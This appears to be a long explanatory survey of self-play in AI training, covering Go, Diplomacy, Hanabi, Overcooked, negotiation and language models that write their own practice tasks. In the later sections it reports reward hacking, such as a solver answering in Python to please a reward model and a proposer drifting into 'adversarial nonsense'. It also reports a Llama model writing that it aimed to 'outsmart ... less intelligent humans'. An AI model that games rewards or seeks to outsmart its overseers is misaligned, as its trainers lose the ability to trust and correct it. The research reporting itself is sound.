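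Missing data is only part of the explanation, though, because it does not account for how little examples of one ring help with another. Humans usually understand the idea after a few examples, whereas KataGo seems to need many and still makes mistakes on new combinations.

Network design might explain the poor generalisation. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu argues that KataGo's errors depend specifically on a large ring of stones. He theorises that the network learned a way of counting a group's liberties (the empty points next to it) that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. A convolutional network passes information from point to point, so it could count the same liberty twice as information travels around the ring.

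A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* considers a similar error with eyes, the enclosed empty points that can make a group impossible to capture. A group with two eyes is safe in almost every training game, so a network that counted one eye twice would rate the ring as almost certainly safe. That would fit KataGo's extreme confidence.

The vision-transformer experiment is strong evidence that the weakness does not require convolution. The transformer program learned from its own games, yet at 512 visits it lost 2.5 per cent of its games even to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. The experiment does not show that the counting theory is wrong, because a transformer might also learn a faulty counting rule. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

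Too little search explains some of these errors better than others. Wu describes the mistake in the gift attack as only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily. He found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's output in these positions. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so the network probably learned to ignore it. Rings are harder because the search uses the network's output both to select moves and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network gives the dangerous moves very low ratings, the search may barely examine them.

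The evidence best supports a combination of rare examples and poor generalisation, with search correcting some of the resulting mistakes. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because playing an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way may discourage exploration. Their experiments cannot separate this from a general weakness of neural networks, since all the programs they tested learned mainly by self-play. They suggest trying training against a varied pool of opponents, or DeepNash's regularised approach, but tested neither in Go.

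### Starting games from other positions

Choosing where training games begin is the most direct way to widen coverage. Wu was doing this before anyone published the ring attack. In the 2021 forum discussion *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, he asked players to send him openings that KataGo misjudged so that he could add them to its training.

He later used many more starting positions to improve KataGo on the small nine-by-nine board. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes several months of extra training on games that began from positions in existing datasets. The resulting network was much stronger on that board than the main networks. But the extra training used only nine-by-nine games, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the starting positions.

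Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) measured that effect directly in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. With probability β, each training game starts from a position drawn at random from recorded play. Otherwise it starts from the normal position. Ordinary self-play continues from there. The method needs only the recorded positions, not the moves players chose in them, so the learner does not have to imitate anyone.

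Lanier and colleagues ran their tests on very small card games, for which they could compute exploitability exactly. One was a three-card version of poker, and another was a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. To make exploration difficult, the researchers replaced each choice with a walk across a grid. To play a card, for example, the learner had to reach the matching square in exactly 10 or 20 steps, and it forfeited the game if it took a single wrong step.

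The recorded positions came from 1,000 games by a scripted player that walked perfectly but chose its cards at random. The learner therefore got examples of situations near the target squares, but not of good strategy.

| Version of Goofspiel | Exploitability with normal starts only | Result with recorded starts |
|---|---|---|
| No walking | Low | Similarly low |
| 10-step walks | Stalled at about 4 to 6 | Substantially lower |
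| 20-step walks | Stalled at about 6, with no meaningful learning | Continued to improve |

The poker game showed the same pattern. Lanier and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each condition, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. In the harder versions of Goofspiel, using recorded starts all the time worked better than using them half the time. Games from the normal start usually ended in a forfeit, and the learner gained little from them.

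Starting training games from recorded positions can cause a new error in games with hidden information. Lanier and colleagues built a game in which the first player makes a secret choice and the second must guess it. If every training game begins after a random choice taken from the data, the second player learns to respond to random choices, although a skilled opponent would choose differently. Training only from recorded positions left exploitability above 0.7, even when the game involved no walking, while ordinary self-play brought it close to zero.

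They reduced the error by starting half the games normally and giving the network an extra input that identified the type of start. The network could then learn a separate policy for normal games while still using skills from the recorded starts. During testing, they always set the input to "normal". In the version with 20-step walks, these changes avoided most of the error and still overcame the exploration problem. Go would not need this correction because both players can see the whole position.

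These results are encouraging, but they come from small games and artificial data. The learner would also have benefited from reaching the missing positions but lacked the skill to do so. KataGo had the skill to build and attack rings, but its own evaluations gave it little reason to.

Recorded games help only if they contain the positions that self-play missed. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness with rings of stones before their adversary did. Ordinary human games would probably have supplied few of the positions KataGo needed, so finding them took an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

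## Games with several stable ways to play

A policy at an exact equilibrium of Go would not have KataGo's blind spots. But in games that reward cooperation or have more than two sides, a program can reach an exact equilibrium and still do badly with people, because such games often have several equilibria and people may be playing a different one.

### Two drivers on a narrow road

Two drivers approach each other, and each chooses to keep left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't.

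| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1 each | 0 each |
| First driver keeps right | 0 each | 1 each |

Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would lose the point. Both keeping right is also an equilibrium. If a self-play learner starts with a slight preference for left, keeping left earns more against its copy, so training strengthens the preference until it always keeps left. Another run of the same program may start with a slight preference for right and end up always keeping right.

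Each program scores 1 with a copy of itself. If half of all runs settle on each side, two programs from separate runs score 0.5 on average, which is no better than choosing at random. Researchers call the score with a copy the self-play score, and the score with a separately trained partner the cross-play score. More training would not close the gap between them, since each program already plays perfectly with a copy of itself.

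In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies from separate training runs can be paired without changing the average score. The first player's equilibrium policy guarantees it an average score of at least v against any opponent, and the second player's equilibrium policy limits the first player to at most v. If one run finds the equilibrium policies x and y, and another finds x′ and y′, then x against y′ still averages exactly v. The two drivers have no such guarantee, because they crash if one follows the equilibrium where both keep left and the other follows the one where both keep right.

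### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players give orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Support only works if it matches the other unit's order exactly, so allies have to expect the same plan. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages and must infer each other's plans from their moves.

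If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Scores always add up to 100 per cent, so the game is zero-sum and seven equally good players average 14.3 per cent each. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to seven players, because the result depends on who helps whom.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA without human games in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so one network proposes a short list for each player. The program computes an approximate equilibrium among these, using a second network to evaluate the resulting positions. It then looks for better responses by changing the orders of neighbouring units, as in the double oracle algorithm, and trains both networks on the result.

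In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after correcting for luck. It was still exploitable, since a network trained specifically to beat it won about 86 per cent of their games. In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that plans with networks trained on human games.

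| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA cannot simply be weaker than SearchBot, because SearchBot does terribly among copies of DORA. The clearest evidence of incompatible equilibria comes from two runs of DORA that used the same method with different random starts, yet each did badly among copies of the other. With only two runs, it is unclear how many such equilibria there are.

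The agent that started from human games did far better among human-like players. But it worked best when the developers kept using the original human-trained network to propose its orders and stopped training early. Without such precautions, even an agent that starts from human play gradually moves away from it.

### Planning with a human anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the human influence in place throughout planning. Their method, piKL, uses a network trained to imitate human moves. This network's policy, τ, is called the anchor. The planner looks for the policy π that maximises

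average value − λ KL(π, τ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human play. The penalty has the same form as those that stop cycling in zero-sum games, but here its purpose is to choose among equilibria. For a single decision, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the average value of action a against the other players' predicted policies. Those predictions depend on each other, so the algorithm repeats the calculation for every player and averages the resulting policies.

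Suppose people keep left 95 per cent of the time, and both drivers use this human policy as their anchor. Solving the formula for both drivers at once gives the following stable outcomes.

| λ | Each driver's chance of keeping left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95.4% |
| 1 | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100%, or about 0.1% |

When λ is 10, the drivers copy people closely, including most of their mistakes. When λ is 1, they still follow the human convention but make fewer than half as many mistakes. When λ is 0.1, the reward for matching the other driver can outweigh the anchor, so if both drivers already keep right, they will continue to do so, even though people nearly always keep left.

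In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that some values of λ made the planner both stronger and more like human players. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6 per cent more accurately.

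A similar effect appeared in chess, where adding anchored search to a network that imitates players rated about 1900 raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent and made it a much stronger player. Good players look ahead, so a model that also looks ahead can resemble them more closely than one that only imitates their moves.

### Diplodocus

Jacob and colleagues used piKL only to choose moves during a game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also used it during self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, trains much as DORA does, but its equilibrium calculation includes a fixed human anchor.

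Diplodocus models other players with a range of λ values, because people differ in how much they rely on habit or calculation. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, usually 0.0001. It can therefore predict human-like behaviour from others without playing like an average human itself.

The agents entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. One of the agents, BRBot, was trained to do as well as possible against a fixed imitation of human play.

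| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the λ values used during training. The tournament's standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, too large to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans. The results are stronger evidence that Diplodocus does better than DORA in games with humans. In a larger test against a mixture of AI agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent and BRBot scored 18 per cent, with standard errors of about 1 percentage point.

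Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Bakhtin and colleagues tracked how well the agents predicted human moves during training. Diplodocus-High grew much stronger while its predictions stayed accurate. DORA moved further from human play as training continued. So did an agent with no anchor, even though it had started from human play.

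### CICERO adds conversation

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta built CICERO for this version (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). CICERO's language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games.

CICERO first plans moves for itself and the player it is addressing. Its language model then writes a message that fits the plan, and filters remove many of the messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93 per cent of CICERO's unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76 per cent of those from a language model that was given neither the plan nor the board.

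Conversation also changes the human anchor. In one example, CICERO plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will withdraw. If England replies with hostility, CICERO predicts about a 90 per cent chance that England will attack. The value term in piKL raises the predicted chance of betrayal if breaking a promise would benefit England greatly, but CICERO has no separate test for lies when making these predictions.

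CICERO played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. Its opponents did not know that they were playing an AI. No version of CICERO without the human anchor played in the league, so the results do not show how much the anchor contributed.

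CICERO exchanged no messages during self-play, because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Its language model learned only from human text, so self-play could not change what its words meant.

Newer language models can play without such specialised training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote a text description of the board that lets ordinary models play the full game, including negotiation. Larger models did best, but even one with 24 billion parameters could reliably complete a match. *DipLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes a language model to make decisions in the game.

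### Hanabi and arbitrary signals

Human games are expensive to collect, so other researchers have tried to make separately trained agents compatible without human data. Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. The players try to build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points.

A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three failed plays end the game. Partners often give hints an extra meaning, so that "green", for example, also means "play this card". These conventions save hints only if both players know them.

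Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested SAD, then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other SAD training runs. In one pair, a player gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Their remedy, other-play, relies on symmetries, which are changes of label that leave the game the same. In Hanabi, swapping the names of the colours changes nothing important. During training, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so a private code such as "blue means discard" stops working. In symbols, other-play maximises

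the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ,

where J is the team's score and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling.

In one simple game, two strangers each pick one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they both pick the same one of the first nine, 0.9 if they both pick the tenth, and nothing otherwise. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separate runs settle on different ones. Strangers who choose at random among the nine average 0.11 points. Other-play leads both players to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can tell apart from the rest.

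Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each combination of methods. Some agents also had to predict whether each card was playable, which encourages them to rely on known facts.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Cross-play scores rose greatly, although self-play scores hardly changed. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, so symmetries were not the only cause of the problem.

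Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with other-play and 9.15 with self-play. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random start, so high cross-play scores between such similar agents did not predict success with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier studies of people playing Hanabi with AI.

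### Off-belief learning

Other-play prevents codes that depend on arbitrary labels, but agents can still invent other codes. In one case, an other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are relabelled.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changed how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. At the first level, the agent treats those actions as random, so a hint that a card is green shows only that it is green. The agent still has a reason to share useful facts, because it assumes that both players will act well from now on. At the next level, it interprets past actions as if a level-one player had made them, and so on.

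In one example game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play agents invent a code for the light and score 10 with the partner they trained with. With a partner from another training run, the codes conflict about half the time, so the average score is about zero. Agents trained with off-belief learning ignore the light and remove the barrier, which earns 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

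In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with a network trained to imitate human players.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first level shows how far agents can get with almost no conventions. Agents at higher levels scored more points and remained compatible with agents from other runs. The last column comes from an imitation of people, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the agents would do with real partners.

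Both methods replace human data with assumptions. Other-play assumes that the developer knows the game's symmetries and that the partner reasons the same way. Off-belief learning assumes that partners build their interpretations from the same starting policy. These are reasonable assumptions about another copy of the algorithm, but people may have learned different conventions.

Neither other-play nor off-belief learning can determine which side of the road a country drives on, because that convention is arbitrary and cannot be worked out from the rules alone. If left and right are interchangeable labels, every policy scores 0.5 under other-play. If both drivers choose at the same time, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side.

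### Recent work on Hanabi

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) makes other-play less reliant on the developer by learning useful relabellings. Agents given 11 learned relabellings coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than agents given all 120 ways to rearrange the colours. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides a more realistic test of play with people. It uses stand-ins for human partners, trained first on more than 100,000 human games and then with regularised reinforcement learning.

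Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of human Hanabi conventions, even if the models were never trained to play the game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested Hanabi-playing programs written by language models, pairing them with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions.

| Policy | Score with the convention bot |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 5.19 |
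| Written by Anthropic's Fable, without a description of the conventions | 14.87 |
| Written by Fable, with a description of the conventions | 20.25 |
| The convention bot with its own copy | 21.05 |

Fable's policy and off-belief learning scored about the same with two of the human stand-ins from the 2025 challenge, so the large difference may be specific to this bot. Even so, a written description of the conventions brought the score of Fable's policy close to what the bot scores when playing with itself.

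Partners that know human conventions may still apply different ones. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small version of Hanabi in which the team had only one life and Gemini 3 Pro hinted at GPT 5.2's two 1s. One was playable, and the other duplicated a card already on the table. Gemini expected GPT to play the newly hinted card. GPT instead followed a common human convention that players hint only at cards worth playing, and played the duplicate.

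### Overcooked and partners with different habits

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which two players share a kitchen and prepare soup. Unlike in Hanabi, both players can see everything, but they still have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained a simple model to imitate human players, then trained agents to cooperate with it.

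Self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than agents trained with that model. The pattern was the same with real players, though weaker. Carroll and colleagues observed that the agents trained with the human model did better because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a varied pool of artificial training partners instead of a model of human play. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains several self-play agents and saves copies at different stages, then trains a new agent to cooperate with all of these copies. With human partners, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or with a human model, and people preferred playing with it.

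This method assumes that the habits in the pool cover those of real partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case where they don't. A human player prefers to make tomato soup, although onion soup would earn more. The partners in the pool all learned to maximise the score, so none of them favours tomatoes. The agent trained with them ignores the player's plan and adds onions, which makes a worthless mixed soup. Adding more partners with the same goal would not fix this, so the pool has to include partners with other preferences.

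*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents with deliberately varied conventions and tested them with 25 people. In one kitchen, only its method, CoMeDi, beat the average of 3.25 that players achieved with an expert human partner, and the margin was barely statistically significant.

Policies written by language models also cooperate well in a newer version of Overcooked. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports that policies written by different models scored higher together than the best previously reported result for agents from separate training runs. This is good evidence that the models share conventions with each other, but the tests did not include human players.

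### When negotiators change the language

The meanings of words are also conventions. If two copies of a model earn points only for the deal they reach, they can change what a word means without losing points, as long as both make the same change. A person who negotiates with one of them would then misunderstand it.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, where they trained small language models on human negotiations. Further training through self-play to maximise the models' score made them better negotiators, but their messages could gradually drift away from understandable English. The researchers therefore alternated self-play with more training on human dialogues. They still listed more varied messages "without diverging from human language" as a goal for future work.

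Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, studied the same game with GPT-3.5, a much more capable model. Two players divide a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items. They exchange messages, then submit separate proposals. If the proposals don't match, both score zero.

In the semi-competitive version, each player receives the value of its own items, up to 10 points. In the cooperative version, both receive the combined value, up to 19. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself, and Liao and colleagues fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They ran ten rounds and collected 1,175 games with human partners.

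| Version and partner | Score before self-play | Best score after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Semi-competitive, with a person | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative, with a person | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The models improved greatly when playing with people as well as with copies of themselves, and people could still understand them. However, their cooperative score with people began to fall before the tenth round.

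Most of the gain came from the models completing more games correctly. In the semi-competitive version, training raised the share of games with people that ended in agreement from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent. When Liao and colleagues looked only at games that ended in agreement, scores with people did not rise with training. The models had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but not to bargain better. Even after training, the players in about half of the semi-competitive games with people missed a deal that would have helped one of them without hurting the other.

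Self-play helped less when the model had already learned the task. After fine-tuning on 300 human games, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people in the semi-competitive version. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5.

Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to develop a private language. They also suggest that a model trained on text by many people may behave more like a varied population than like a single player. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The semi-competitive models used fewer different words as training went on, although their English stayed understandable.

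The strictly competitive version had the worst results, although the theory of self-play is strongest for two-player zero-sum games. Each player's reward was its own value minus the other's. The models reached more agreements with copies of themselves but did not improve against GPT-4, and in early tests they routinely failed to reach agreements with people. Few games earned a positive score, so the models had little successful play to learn from.

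## Language models that set their own problems

A model can get enough successes to learn from if one copy of it writes tasks that another copy can solve some of the time. This can raise scores on human-written tests without any human-written practice problems. In long runs, though, the tasks tend to become useless or repetitive, and the gains stop or reverse.

### The loop and its rewards

A typical round has five steps:

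1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, such as maths questions or short programs.
2. A filter removes tasks that are badly formed.
3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ.
4. A verifier checks the attempts. The share that pass is the task's solve rate, s.
5. Training makes the solver's successful attempts more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write tasks like the ones that earned it a high reward.

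The proposer's reward usually depends on the solve rate. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

reward = 1 − 2 × |s − ½|.

If the solver always fails, s is 0 and the reward is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. If it succeeds half the time, the reward is 1. If it always succeeds, the reward is 0 again.

Problems of middling difficulty are useful because common training methods compare each attempt with the average attempt at the same task. If all the attempts pass or all fail, none is better than average and the solver learns nothing. If the solver passes with probability s, the variance of its pass-or-fail score is s(1 − s), which is zero when s is 0 or 1 and largest when s is ½. Pollack and Blair's backgammon players benefited from evenly matched opponents for much the same reason.

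Other systems reward the proposer differently. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer's reward is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), it is the negative of the solver's average score. The solver's score there is not pass-or-fail, but the table uses its average as a solve rate for comparison.

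| Solve rate | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Language Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks the solver can still occasionally solve, whereas Language Self-Play gives it for tasks the solver always fails. This part of Language Self-Play's reward therefore doesn't discourage impossible tasks.

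### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero uses one model as both proposer and solver. Every task involves a short Python program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. There are three kinds:

- The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- It sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce that output.
- It sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it has not seen.

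The proposer writes programs and inputs, but Python runs them to get the outputs, so the proposer can set a pointless task but cannot teach the solver a wrong answer. The filter rejects programs that crash, use packages that might damage the computer, or give different outputs when run twice. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one program at the start, which returned its input. After that, the proposer saw a few earlier tasks each time, with an instruction to write something different.

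They trained coding versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and tested them on nine human-written maths and coding benchmarks.

| Parameters | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Most of its gain was in maths, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs.

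On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps, so these runs do not show where the larger models would have levelled off.

It is unclear how much a trained proposer matters. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general 7-billion-parameter model only to solve tasks, not to propose them, its score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained it to do both. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on tasks the model could write without being rewarded for writing them. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's instructions had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8, possibly because the new tasks were less varied.

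One model in the study, from Meta's Llama family, wrote during its reasoning that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that this kind of training still needs human oversight, even if people no longer write the tasks.

### R-Zero

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model and trains them separately, one as proposer and one as solver. The proposer writes maths questions, and no program checks the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct, so the solver's score, s, measures how often its answers agree with each other.

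In each round, the proposer trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions where three to seven of its ten answers agreed. The proposer loses some of its reward when many questions in a batch have similar wording, which is meant to discourage repetition.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which one model played both roles. These are the average scores on seven maths benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters.

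| Rounds | Separate proposer and solver | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 43.9 |

About five-sixths of the gain came in the first round, and performance fell after the third. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Larger models improved for longer, but every size tested eventually declined.

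The shared model also peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model to write and solve problems, but Python determines the answers, which may be why sharing did not cause the same early decline.

### Language Self-Play

Kuba and colleagues extended the loop to open-ended instructions, which rarely have a single correct answer. One Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote the instructions and responded to them. A separate reward model, trained to predict which responses people would prefer, scored the responses. The training needed no existing set of instructions, but it still depended on earlier judgements of what makes a good response.

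OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the original model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Because ties count separately, a model that had not improved would win about a third of the time.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions | 40.9% |
| Language Self-Play, basic version | 40.1% |
| Language Self-Play with an added quality score | 40.6% |
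| Ordinary training, then the basic version | 40.0% |
| Ordinary training, then the version with the quality score | 43.1% |

Self-play nearly matched training on existing instructions. It also helped after that training, but only when it used the quality score, which came from a frozen copy of the original model. The final model improved greatly on one set of conversational questions but got worse on another set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues think this happened because the proposer's instructions were too orderly.

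They say training with the quality score could continue "effectively, indefinitely". But they report only final scores, so it is unclear when the gains ended.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

A solve rate measures how hard a task is for the current solver, but not whether practising that task helps with anything else. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty can therefore learn to write tasks that are hard but useless for training.

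In some experiments without the quality score, Language Self-Play degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also exploited an earlier reward model by answering most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. The quality score, which awarded up to seven points for clear instructions and helpful responses, was meant to prevent both problems.

Published examples of the proposer's instructions become more extreme as training proceeds. The example after 500 training steps is a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. After 1,000 steps, it is a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single scuba tank. After 1,500, it is a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver's responses to the last two begin with a statement that the request might be impossible.

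The proposer can also benefit from errors. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer starts from a known answer and writes a question that the solver must research online. It could win every time by writing a question that does not lead to that answer. Lu and colleagues therefore keep a question only if the solver can answer it correctly from the documents the proposer found.

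Such checks remove impossible tasks but leave solvable, pointless ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in much longer training runs than earlier work. They chose 3,323 theorems written for the proof checker Lean and tried to prove as many as possible. Software had translated most of them from human-written maths problems, which ranged from school to undergraduate level.

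The proposer, solver and a third role, the Guide, all began as the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion parameters. In each round:

1. For every theorem the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that might help.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each original and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
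4. A new theorem earns a difficulty score of zero if the solver never proved it or if it was among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. Otherwise it earns 1 − s.
5. The Guide rates the new theorem's quality, and the proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by this rating.

The Guide rates relevance to the unsolved theorem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if there are unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. If complexity is 3 or 4, the rating is zero. Otherwise it is

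relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero.

Suppose a new theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions. Its quality rating is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, its difficulty score is 0.75, so the proposer receives 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 out of a possible 7. A theorem with the same solve rate but a complexity of 3 would receive nothing.

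Bailey and colleagues shaped this rubric with their own judgement. They ran a long test, read the theorems that the proposer generated, identified their flaws and instructed the Guide to mark such theorems down. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples from another model, GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave ratings in a usable format only about 55 per cent of the time. The Guide did not change during the main run.

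### What kept the theorems useful

To estimate where each method would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

Here C is the number of proof attempts, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the share the curve eventually approaches. M is the number of attempts at which half of the improvement has happened, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. The paper compares the full method with three reduced versions and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems.

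| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Levels off at an estimated 67.1% |
| No Guide | Levels off at an estimated 65.5% |
| Proposer never trained | Worse than without the Guide, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Proposer not shown the unsolved theorems, and no Guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

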